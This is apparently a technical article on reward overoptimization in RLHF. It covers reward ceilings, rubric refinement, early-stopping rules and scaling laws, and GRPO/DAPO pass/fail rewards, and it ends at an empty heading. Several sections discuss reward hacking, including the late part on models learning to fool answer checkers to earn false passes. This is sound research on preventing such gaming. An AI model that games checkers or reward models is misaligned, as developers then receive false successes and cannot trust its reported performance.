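Where the curve rises also matters. A sigmoid shifted three points to the right gave low win rates early on, because the reward barely changed near the starting scores. The curve then rose abruptly, and overoptimization followed.

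### Why a fixed ceiling helped and a running clip failed

In separate runs, Fu and colleagues replaced every score above 5 with 5. This fixed ceiling reduced overoptimization, as did raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, but clipping around the running mean did no better than using raw scores.

The moving window is a plausible reason. If scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the reward ceiling is 2. If the average later rises to 6 and the standard deviation stays the same, the ceiling rises to 8, so a response that scores 8 receives a reward of 2 early in training and 8 later. The clip limits the extra reward for scoring far above the policy's recent responses, but the whole policy can still drift towards text that the reward model overrates, and the ceiling rises with it.

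This can't be the whole explanation, because min-max rescaling also uses running statistics and worked well. With clipping, a one-point increase in score always adds 1 to the reward within the clipping window, whereas with min-max rescaling the amount depends on the range of scores seen so far. If scores have ranged from −5 to 5, a one-point increase adds 0.1, but if the maximum later reaches 15, it adds only 0.05.

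PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so dividing the reward by ten changes the best policy in the same way as multiplying the penalty by ten. The main comparison used a very light penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005. Min-max and PAR may therefore have worked partly by strengthening the penalty relative to the reward. Unlike the experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, this one did not compare methods at equal KL divergence, so it can't separate the effect of a stronger penalty from the benefit of flattening high scores.

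### Critic stability and the weaker effect under GRPO

Fu and colleagues also attribute PAR's success to its effect on the critic, the separate network that predicts reward in PPO. Very large rewards make the critic's errors large and erratic, which distorts the advantages and makes updates too aggressive. Fu and colleagues measured smaller and steadier critic errors with PAR. They also prove that if the reward at each token stays between −1 and 1, the variance of the total that the critic predicts is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is one million, so the measurements are much stronger evidence for the explanation than the theorem is.

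GRPO has no critic, so it offers a way to test the explanation. In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained four models on conversations about helpfulness, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO with raw scores, Gemma2-9B broke down after about 2,600 steps. Its win rate fell to zero and its proxy reward collapsed too, while PAR kept training stable. Under GRPO, neither reward led to a collapse in any of the four models. Mild overoptimization appeared late in training with Gemma2-9B under both rewards. The two larger differences went in opposite directions:

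| Model trained with GRPO | Final win rate, raw scores | Final win rate, PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | about 52% | about 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | about 84% | about 81% |

An unstable critic is a good explanation for the collapses. A policy that was exploiting the reward model would keep its high proxy reward, so a fall in both proxy reward and win rate suggests that training itself had failed. But an unstable critic can't explain all overoptimization, because it also occurs under GRPO, which has no critic. Llama3.1-8B's win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% while its proxy reward kept rising, and PAR only reduced the decline.

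Another, simpler reason to expect less from PAR under GRPO is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which stretches a flattened reward back out. If three responses score 4, 5 and 6 points above r_ref, PAR gives them nearly equal rewards of 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. After normalization, their advantages are −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for the raw scores, so most of the incentive to write the highest-scoring response has returned. Normalization doesn't undo a hard cap, because responses with equal rewards get equal advantages. Moving from PPO to GRPO thus both removes the critic and weakens the saturation, and the comparison can't show which change matters more.

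### The best reward within fixed bounds

If a developer limits rewards to between 0 and B, the best choice in theory is a reward with two levels, not a smooth curve. Wang, Lin and colleagues, who proved this, also show where to put the threshold. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer chooses a reward, and the model adopts the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty.

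Let u(y) be the value of response y to the user. Raising the reward for y slightly changes the user's average value at the rate

(π(y) / β) × (u(y) − average of u under π).

The change is positive for any response better than the policy's average. The developer should therefore set the reward to B for every such response and to 0 for all others. At the optimum, the threshold equals the average value of the resulting policy's responses.

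The earlier four-response example illustrates this, with the proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 6 as the values, the parameter B set to 2 and β set to 1. If responses C and D earn 2 while responses A and B earn 0, the policy's average proxy reward is 1.56. C and D are above that average and A and B are below it, so the threshold is consistent. True reward is 1.27, slightly higher than the 1.22 from capping the proxy at 2, because response B no longer earns partial credit.

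However, the theorem assumes that the developer knows the true values. If B rises to 4, the threshold rises to 2.58, only D qualifies, and average true reward falls to −0.62. A two-level reward does not protect against a response that the proxy wrongly ranks highest unless the bound is low enough to keep the threshold below the good responses too.

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested a smoothed version of their reward by using it to guide Qwen3-8B's choice of tokens, without training the model. They compared it with a plain cap under two guidance methods, Controlled Decoding and ARGS. The figures are average scores from the reward model used for guidance.

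| Guidance | Controlled Decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Raw reward | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Plain cap | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Smoothed two-level reward | 3.37 | 3.40 |

They conclude that capping erases the differences among good responses, so that excellent and acceptable responses receive the same reward during guidance. The Controlled Decoding result fits this conclusion, since the cap removed almost all of the improvement, but under ARGS the capped reward did slightly better than the raw reward. Scores from the guiding reward model also can't show whether the erased differences were real.

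Another experiment used GPT-4 as an outside judge. With strong guidance from uncapped rewards, ARGS raised the reward model's scores, but GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as the unguided model's in fewer than 40% of comparisons. Tighter caps lowered the reward model's scores but improved GPT-4's ratings. With a cap of 2, GPT-4's ratings did not decline even under strong guidance.

The smoothed reward's success is also only a loose test of the theorem. The method finds the threshold by giving extra weight to sampled responses above it. In theory, that weight is exp(B/β), which could exceed 100 with these experiments' settings, but the experimenters limited it to 2 for numerical stability. Their thresholds were therefore lower than the theorem's.

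### Accuracy among the best responses

Ceilings deal with an unreliable scorer by ignoring its highest scores. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for making those scores reliable instead. Two of them, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch, had also worked on the log-sigmoid transformation.

Their theorem measures a response's quality by its rank among the reference policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. It assumes that the proxy's scores cover the same range but may rank responses in the wrong order. The KL divergence of the best policy then depends only on β, and its average quality is a weighted average over proxy scores s, with weights proportional to exp(s/β). With β at 0.1, the top tenth of proxy scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half carries less than 1%, so average quality depends mostly on how accurate the proxy is among the responses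 it scores highest.

When the proxy reverses the order of the best responses, the win rate looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but falls as the divergence grows. If the proxy ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly, the win rate still approaches the ideal at moderate divergence.

To improve accuracy at the top, Zhang and colleagues refined rubrics by having GPT-4.1 compare two good answers to the same prompt and add criteria that captured what distinguished them. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the refined rubrics. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from several strong models.

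| Rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Accuracy on high-quality pairs | Accuracy on low-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

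The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the rubric scored GPT-4.1's preferred response higher. Ties count as errors, which helps explain the figures below 50%.

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair supports the theory most clearly. The great pair produced a rubric that was more accurate on high-quality responses and less accurate on low-quality ones, and the model trained on it did better. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because the diverse pairs gave slightly lower accuracy on high-quality responses but still produced the better model. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. But scores also rose on HealthBench, which uses criteria from physicians, from 0.300 with the unrefined rubric to 0.351 with the diverse pairs.

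### When a ceiling is better than the scores above it

The model in *Chasing the Tail* can be used to work out the effect of a cap, although the paper does not test one. Suppose that the KL penalty is very weak and the cap covers the top tenth of responses. An uncapped policy ends up at the best response (quality 1.00) if the proxy ranks that tenth perfectly, and at the worst response in the tenth (quality 0.90) if the proxy ranks it in reverse. A cap gives every response in the tenth the same reward, so the policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy, and average quality is 0.95 in both cases. A cap therefore improves quality when the responses that the proxy scores highest are worse than the average response above the cap.

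The proxy's errors do more harm when it gives a top score to a terrible response, like D in the four-response example. Zhang and colleagues' reversed rankings only reorder good responses, so they understate how bad errors can be. Their formula still covers the worse case, because its weights depend on the proxy's score, not the response's real quality.

A developer could check this by asking trusted judges to compare responses that score above a proposed ceiling. Agreement with the reward model on most pairs would be encouraging but not sufficient, because training favors the few responses with the most extreme scores. The check should therefore use the highest-scoring responses from the policy being trained. The developer should also repeat it as the policy changes, because responses that the reward model scores unreliably can become more common during training, as they did in Dai and colleagues'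 runs.

The effect of a reward cap also depends on how much the responses above it differ in quality. For harmlessness, a polite refusal may be nearly as good as any response can be, so ignoring further differences does little harm. But an excellent medical answer may differ from a great one by recommending urgent imaging, and if a cap gives both the same reward, the model gets no training signal to learn that difference.

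Developers can also combine improving the scorer with capping it. A rubric has a ceiling, which a response reaches by meeting every criterion, and adding criteria that separate tied responses raises that ceiling. A developer could likewise raise a reward model's cap after making the model more accurate on high-scoring responses. Zhang and colleagues' best rubrics delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it, so a ceiling might have helped late in training even with those rubrics.

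## Stopping training before the proxy fails

A developer who stops training early instead of capping the reward needs to know roughly when true reward will peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure that peak carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Locating a peak takes many measurements of small differences, which would have required a very large number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. In the main experiments, the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already learned to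 imitate human demonstrations.

The researchers raised proxy reward using PPO without a KL penalty and using best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n responses to a prompt and the response with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the distribution of chosen responses has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the model's ordinary distribution. This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

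Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure gold reward relative to the starting policy. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the method and the proxy. A larger a makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger b makes overoptimization set in sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

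Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge, which shows that the gold model is itself only a stand-in for human judgment.

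### Calculating the peak

The peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

where gold reward is b × d. The table works through both cases with invented coefficients.

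| | Best-of-n, a = 1, b = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, a = 1, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.00 | 2.72 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4.0 nats | 7.4 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 16.0 nats | 54.6 nats |

In the best-of-n case, a divergence of 4 nats means choosing from about 147 responses.

The top of the curve is fairly flat, so a developer doesn't have to find it exactly. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, a policy at x times the best distance d keeps x(1 − log x) of the maximum gain. Stopping at half the best KL divergence keeps 95% of it, and stopping at double keeps 92%. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run half as long as the best one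 therefore keeps about 85% of the gain and a run twice as long keeps 61%, so stopping too early loses less than stopping too late.

Because the top is flat, a developer who mispredicts the peak also loses little of the gain. In the example, lowering b by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45, moves the peak from 7.4 to 11.5 nats. A developer who still stopped at 7.4 nats would keep 98% of the available gain.

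But fitting a and b requires gold scores, and proxy scores can't replace them. The proxy reward kept rising roughly in line with d well after the gold reward peaked, and Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that predicted it satisfactorily.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more training. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew while *a* stayed about the same, so gold reward peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training a proxy on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training it on 8,000 different ones did.

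Policy size had little effect on when the proxy failed. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warn that neither model was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The pattern may not hold for models that are.

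A KL divergence chosen as the stopping point for one optimization method doesn't apply to another. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve gold reward and to reach overoptimization. KL divergence also includes changes to the policy that are unrelated to reward.

Some kinds of proxy error give no reason to stop training. Suppose the proxy equals gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of gold reward on average, however far optimization goes. For gold reward to fall, the error must be of another kind, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a preference for long answers that persists at lengths where extra words no longer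 help.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy's divergence level off sooner, but gold reward at any given divergence was the same with or without a penalty. In this experiment, a developer could therefore have matched the gold reward of any penalized run by training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment. This fits the formula for the best policy, in which the penalty's strength determines how far the policy moves but doesn't change how the proxy ranks responses.

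But the two methods didn't produce the same policy. At the same divergence, the penalized policy earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward. In a forum discussion that Gao started under the name leogao, the researchers guessed that this was because a penalized run takes more steps to reach a given divergence, and the extra steps may exploit the proxy further. They also said they were less confident in the equivalence than in their other results, because it had failed with some other training settings.

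### Later measurements

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the constraint on divergence was weak, the model was often best after only a quarter of the training data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d did about equally well, so the evidence supports the rise and fall more than the exact formula.

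Policy size mattered more here than in the earlier experiments. A model with one billion parameters showed overoptimization almost at once, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it and showed little or none under one of the three algorithms. This may be because the language model also acts as its own reward model in these methods, so enlarging it improves the proxy as well as the policy. Gao and colleagues had already found that better proxies delay the peak.

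A developer who reaches the peak can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of k such rounds, assuming that a and b stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up. Gold reward at a total distance d is then

d(a − b log d + b log k).

This formula predicts that k rounds of training move the peak k times as far from the starting policy and make it k times as high as a single round does. With the coefficients in the table, a second round would raise the peak from 1.36 to 2.72. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for large k, because each round would then cover too short a distance for the original curve to hold.

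In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a policy of 410 million parameters for four rounds. In each round, a gold reward model of seven billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, gold reward turned negative once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high divergences, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Retraining the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best.

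The results were much worse when each round continued from the previous round's policy, as the formula of Gao and colleagues assumes. A policy that had overoptimized by the second round did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which left later training little to learn from. Restarting from the reference policy each round was the most reliable choice. Stopping too late is therefore a more serious mistake when the next round starts from the resulting policy.

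Two recent papers extend these measurements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyses how to set the KL budget from the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model, since the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks must depend on that number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold reward against KL divergence for different sizes of policy and reward model, where the reward models write out their judgements as text. Its KL records are incomplete, and it does not fit a scaling law to those curves.

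### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that requires only an upper bound on how much the proxy and the true reward can disagree. It does not require measuring the true reward during training.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions given less weight. These frequencies form a list of numbers, η. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action and adding up the results gives the policy's average reward. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies, and the angle between two directions measures how much their reward functions disagree. At 0°, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically.

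Early in training, the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90°, true reward rises too. But the agent can't take an action more than 100% of the time. When the policy reaches such a limit, training has to continue along it, and the new direction may lower true reward.

Suppose training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. Proxy reward then grows by cos φ × ‖R‖ for each unit of change in η, where ‖R‖ is the most that it could grow per unit. If the true reward is at most θ away from the proxy, it could be as much as φ + θ away from the direction of movement. True reward can fall only when that sum exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

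(gain in proxy reward) / (change in η) < sin θ × ‖R‖.

For example, if the developer believes the angle is at most 30°, training should stop when the gain per unit of change drops below half its maximum. If the limit is 10°, training can continue until the gain per unit drops below 17% of its maximum. If the gain per unit falls steadily during training, the rule selects the policy in the run with the best worst-case true reward. Karwowski and colleagues expect this condition to hold approximately.

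Experiments tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. The calculations used exact tables of values instead of neural networks. The experiments paired true rewards with proxies at various angles and optimized each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of them, true reward rose to a peak and then fell. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment.

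The rule loses a lot of reward because it stops training as soon as *any* true reward within the permitted angle could start to fall, although most of the others would still be rising. In about four-fifths of the experiments, the true reward would not have fallen, so stopping early could only lose reward.

One objection is that such a rule would stop too early to be useful. Suppose an agent learns a platform game in which the proxy is distance travelled to the right. At first, moving right also makes the agent more likely to fall into a pit. A rule that guarded against a decrease in any reward that early training improves, including a reward for falling into pits, would have to stop before the agent learned to jump. The limit on the angle can avoid this if it is tight enough to exclude rewards so unlike the proxy. With a limit of 60°, training still has to stop when the gain per unit drops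 below 87% of its maximum.

If the assumed limit on the angle is too large, training stops earlier than necessary, but true reward is still guaranteed not to fall. If the limit is too small, that guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case true reward falls as far as it would without the stopping rule.

The rule would also be difficult to apply to a language model. The situations are all the texts the model might have written so far, so a developer would have to estimate η from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues say may be expensive and noisy. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of true reward where these are available. A developer who can afford many such judgements might do better to have the experts rate saved copies of the model directly.

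### Signals for stopping in practice

Fresh human ratings are the most direct signal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a high reward-model score is not enough and recommends checking the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. However, detecting small differences takes many ratings. If people prefer one checkpoint to another 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500 comparisons for that result to be two standard errors above 50%. Near the peak, neighbouring checkpoints may differ by less than this, although choosing the wrong one then does little harm.

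Human ratings can also miss what people want. In the forum discussion, leogao distinguished three gaps in RLHF. The reward model may be wrong about unfamiliar responses, it may fail to capture its training data, and the data may not reflect what people intend. Fresh ratings can reveal the first two problems, but not the third if the raters are still judging by what looks good.

A held-out reward model, trained on different comparisons from the one that supplies the reward, requires far fewer resources and can score every saved copy. It works only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training reward model. Reward models trained on similar data may both score long answers too highly, and then both scores keep rising as quality falls. Average scores can also hide disagreement. Wolf and colleagues compared whole distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that the distributions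 moved apart again at high KL divergence, which the averages did not fully show.

A reward model that is accurate on a validation set may still be a poor monitor. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes experiments in which reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on validation tasks than models that gave only a verdict. This advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against the reward models.

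Benchmark scores need no human raters and may share fewer errors with the reward model. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for cloud platforms that run many customers' training jobs. The platform ends an RLHF run when its benchmark score falls at two evaluations in a row, and keeps the best earlier copy of the model. They tested the rule in a simulator with invented training curves. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the benchmark score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it kept improving, apart from noise.

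| Stopping rule | Stops that were correct | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed stop at 65% of the run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The training loss did badly because it levelled off at about the same point in both kinds of run. EvalStop's advantage narrowed when the benchmark was noisier. At the highest noise level, 81% of its stops were correct and it ended 14% of healthy runs. Checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%.

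These figures show that the rule can detect a decline in a simulated curve that was designed to decline. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on real training records. A more basic problem is that the benchmark might not decline at all. In the medical experiment with Qwen3-4B, a rule based on the detailed criteria would have let training continue while scores on the physicians' criteria collapsed.

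*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses an internal indicator called MOP, which detects outlier responses in the reward model's internal representation. With Llama2-7B, stopping when MOP detected reward hacking gave better results than a KL penalty in GPT-4 evaluations. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting which policies training can reach. The result also shows that the equivalence Gao and colleagues observed between penalties and early stopping doesn't always hold.

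Ordinary training statistics are less useful. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones had much relation to its win rate. Under a saturating reward such as PAR, a plateau in the reward could serve as another cue, though it shows only that little improvement remains by the reward model's measure.

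### How a stopping signal becomes a proxy

A signal is most trustworthy when it has played no part in shaping the model. Each time a developer uses it to choose between models, the chosen model's score becomes a less reliable guide to its quality. Suppose 20 saved copies of a model are equally good, and a benchmark measures each with a standard error of two points. On average, the highest score will be 3.7 points too high. With 100 copies, it will be 5 points too high.

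If copies of the model differ in benchmark score only because of noise, picking the highest scorer exaggerates the result but doesn't make the model worse. The greater danger is that some copies score well because of a flaw in the benchmark, such as higher scores for confident wording. A developer who keeps those copies, adjusts the training data to produce more like them and then selects again is optimizing for the benchmark, even though the benchmark isn't part of the reward. One remedy is to set aside a second test, or a batch of human ratings, that isn't used for any of these choices.

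Alignment researchers have debated in online forums how much early stopping helps. Some argue that a developer who stops training when a second measure is high is in effect selecting for the sum of the two measures. Early stopping would then be reinforcement learning on a different reward, and a sufficiently thorough search would exploit the second measure too.

The other side replies that if the second measure is part of the reward, every update makes responses that score well on it more likely, including those that exploit its flaws. No update depends on a measure used only to decide when to stop, so the developer can choose only among models that training on the first reward produced. Choosing the best of 12 runs provides at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of selection, which is very little compared with the effect of thousands of updates.

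This reply is strong for a single decision. If one run in 10,000 would produce a model that games the stopping signal, choosing among 12 independent runs yields such a model at most 12 times in 10,000. This limit has the same form as the quantilizer's bound on harm and weakens with repetition in the same way. A team that chooses ten times in a row among 12 variants, building on the winner each time, applies up to 36 bits of selection. By then the stopping signal may have influenced the model a great deal, even though it never supplied a gradient.

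One participant in the debate proposed measuring the difference by training two reward models on separate samples of preferences from the same gold model. Researchers would use one as the reward and the other to decide when to stop, then compare the resulting gold reward with the gold reward from other ways of using the same data. They could also give the second reward model harder or deliberately altered examples, to see whether a monitor with different weaknesses stops training at a better point.

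## Pass/fail rewards and why a ceiling does not prevent cheating

With pass/fail rewards, GRPO training partly stops on its own, because a problem provides no further training signal once every response to it passes. But a response can also pass by exploiting a flaw in the checker, and the reward ceiling does not prevent this.

### Eight answers to one problem

In the notation of *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, GRPO gives response i an advantage of

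A_i = (r_i − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failing one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the two passing answers more likely and the tokens of the six failing answers less likely.

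| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens when all eight fail. In both cases the standard deviation is also zero, so in practice programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

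This stop takes effect gradually and can reverse. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will produce eight passes in 43% of groups, and one that solves it 99% of the time will do so in 92%. If the model later gets the problem wrong once in eight tries, the failing answer has an advantage of −2.65 and training on it resumes. Updates from other problems, and a KL penalty if the developer uses one, can also change how the model answers a problem it already solves.

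The height of the ceiling makes no difference. DAPO gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, which produces exactly the advantages in the table. A reward of 100 for a pass would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. A developer who uses GRPO therefore can't weaken the incentive to pass by lowering the reward for passing.

Adding another component to the reward can keep training going after every answer to a problem is correct. DAPO includes a penalty for long answers that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to a full point at 20,480. Suppose all eight answers are correct but one is 18,432 tokens long and loses half a point. After normalization its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had been wrong. Unless something else prevented it, GRPO would keep training on solved problems to make the answers shorter.

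### Moving effort to unsolved problems

As a model improves, a growing share of prompts get only passing answers. A batch of fixed size then contains fewer prompts that provide a training signal, and the update becomes smaller and noisier. DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling. It samples answers to more prompts than it needs, drops every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. Because it checks only correctness, it also drops the group with the one long answer.

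ByteDance's team trained Qwen2.5-32B this way, with 16 answers per prompt, and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes to the algorithm raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. This was the largest single gain, but the team added dynamic sampling last and didn't test it alone. Training took about as long as before because the extra sampling reduced the number of update steps needed.

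Finding useful groups gets harder as problems approach being solved. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many answers a model must write to one problem, on average, before it has at least one pass and one fail. With a pass rate of p, the number is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1,

which is 3 at a pass rate of 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

The filter also drops hard problems. With eight answers per prompt, a problem that the model solves 2% of the time has no passing answer in 85% of groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this confines training to problems of medium difficulty, and proposes sampling more answers to the hard ones instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that on hard problems the filter strengthens the average push away from wrong answers more than the push towards right ones. At a pass rate of 5% with groups of eight, the average push away from a wrong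 answer grows about 3.3-fold, while the push towards a right one hardly changes. This is because most wrong answers are in groups where every answer fails and every advantage is zero, and the filter removes those groups from the average. The advantages within each surviving group still sum to zero, so the imbalance is smaller than the 3.3-fold increase suggests.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which training with DAPO's dynamic sampling filter did worse than training without it. The paper attributes this to the filter, which it says can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. But DAPO drops whole prompts, so either the explanation is wrong or the experiment tested a different procedure.

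With dynamic sampling, the ceiling still ends learning on each solved problem, but the developer uses the saved effort on unsolved ones, so the run as a whole keeps raising the probability of a pass.

### A false pass earns the same reward

Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that tests only the final answer can't distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess. It can also pass a mistaken solution when the model isn't cheating. DAPO's developers rewrote their problems so that each answer is a whole number, which makes checking more reliable. In one case the original answer was 11 − 2√6, and the new answer is the sum of the three numbers in it, 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. A model that wrongly arrived at 10 − 3√6 would also answer 19 and receive the full reward.

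Cheating is more serious because a model can learn to fool many kinds of purpose-built checks. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 99% of the time and otherwise tries to fool the checker, succeeding in 90% of those tries. Cheats then make up only 1.5% of the passes on an easy problem, where honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, but 48% on a hard problem, where honest attempts succeed 1% of the time. If a group of eight attempts contains one honest pass, one successful cheat and six failures, both passes have an advantage of 1.73, so the update reinforces them equally.

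Even the ideal policy described earlier, which always passes and otherwise stays as close as possible to the reference policy, would keep that proportion. On the hard problem it would cheat 48% of the time, up from 1%. Real training could easily produce more cheating, since learning to attempt a reliable cheat is probably easier for a network than learning to solve a hard problem.

Dynamic sampling increases the exposure to cheating in this example because, as easy problems drop out, more of each batch consists of hard ones, where a larger share of passes is false. If cheating spreads until all eight answers to a problem pass, the advantages return to zero and the filter discards the problem as if it were solved. Lowering the reward for a pass would not change this. The developer has to fix the checker, or detect the cheating answers and give them a lower reward.

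### Evidence from trained models

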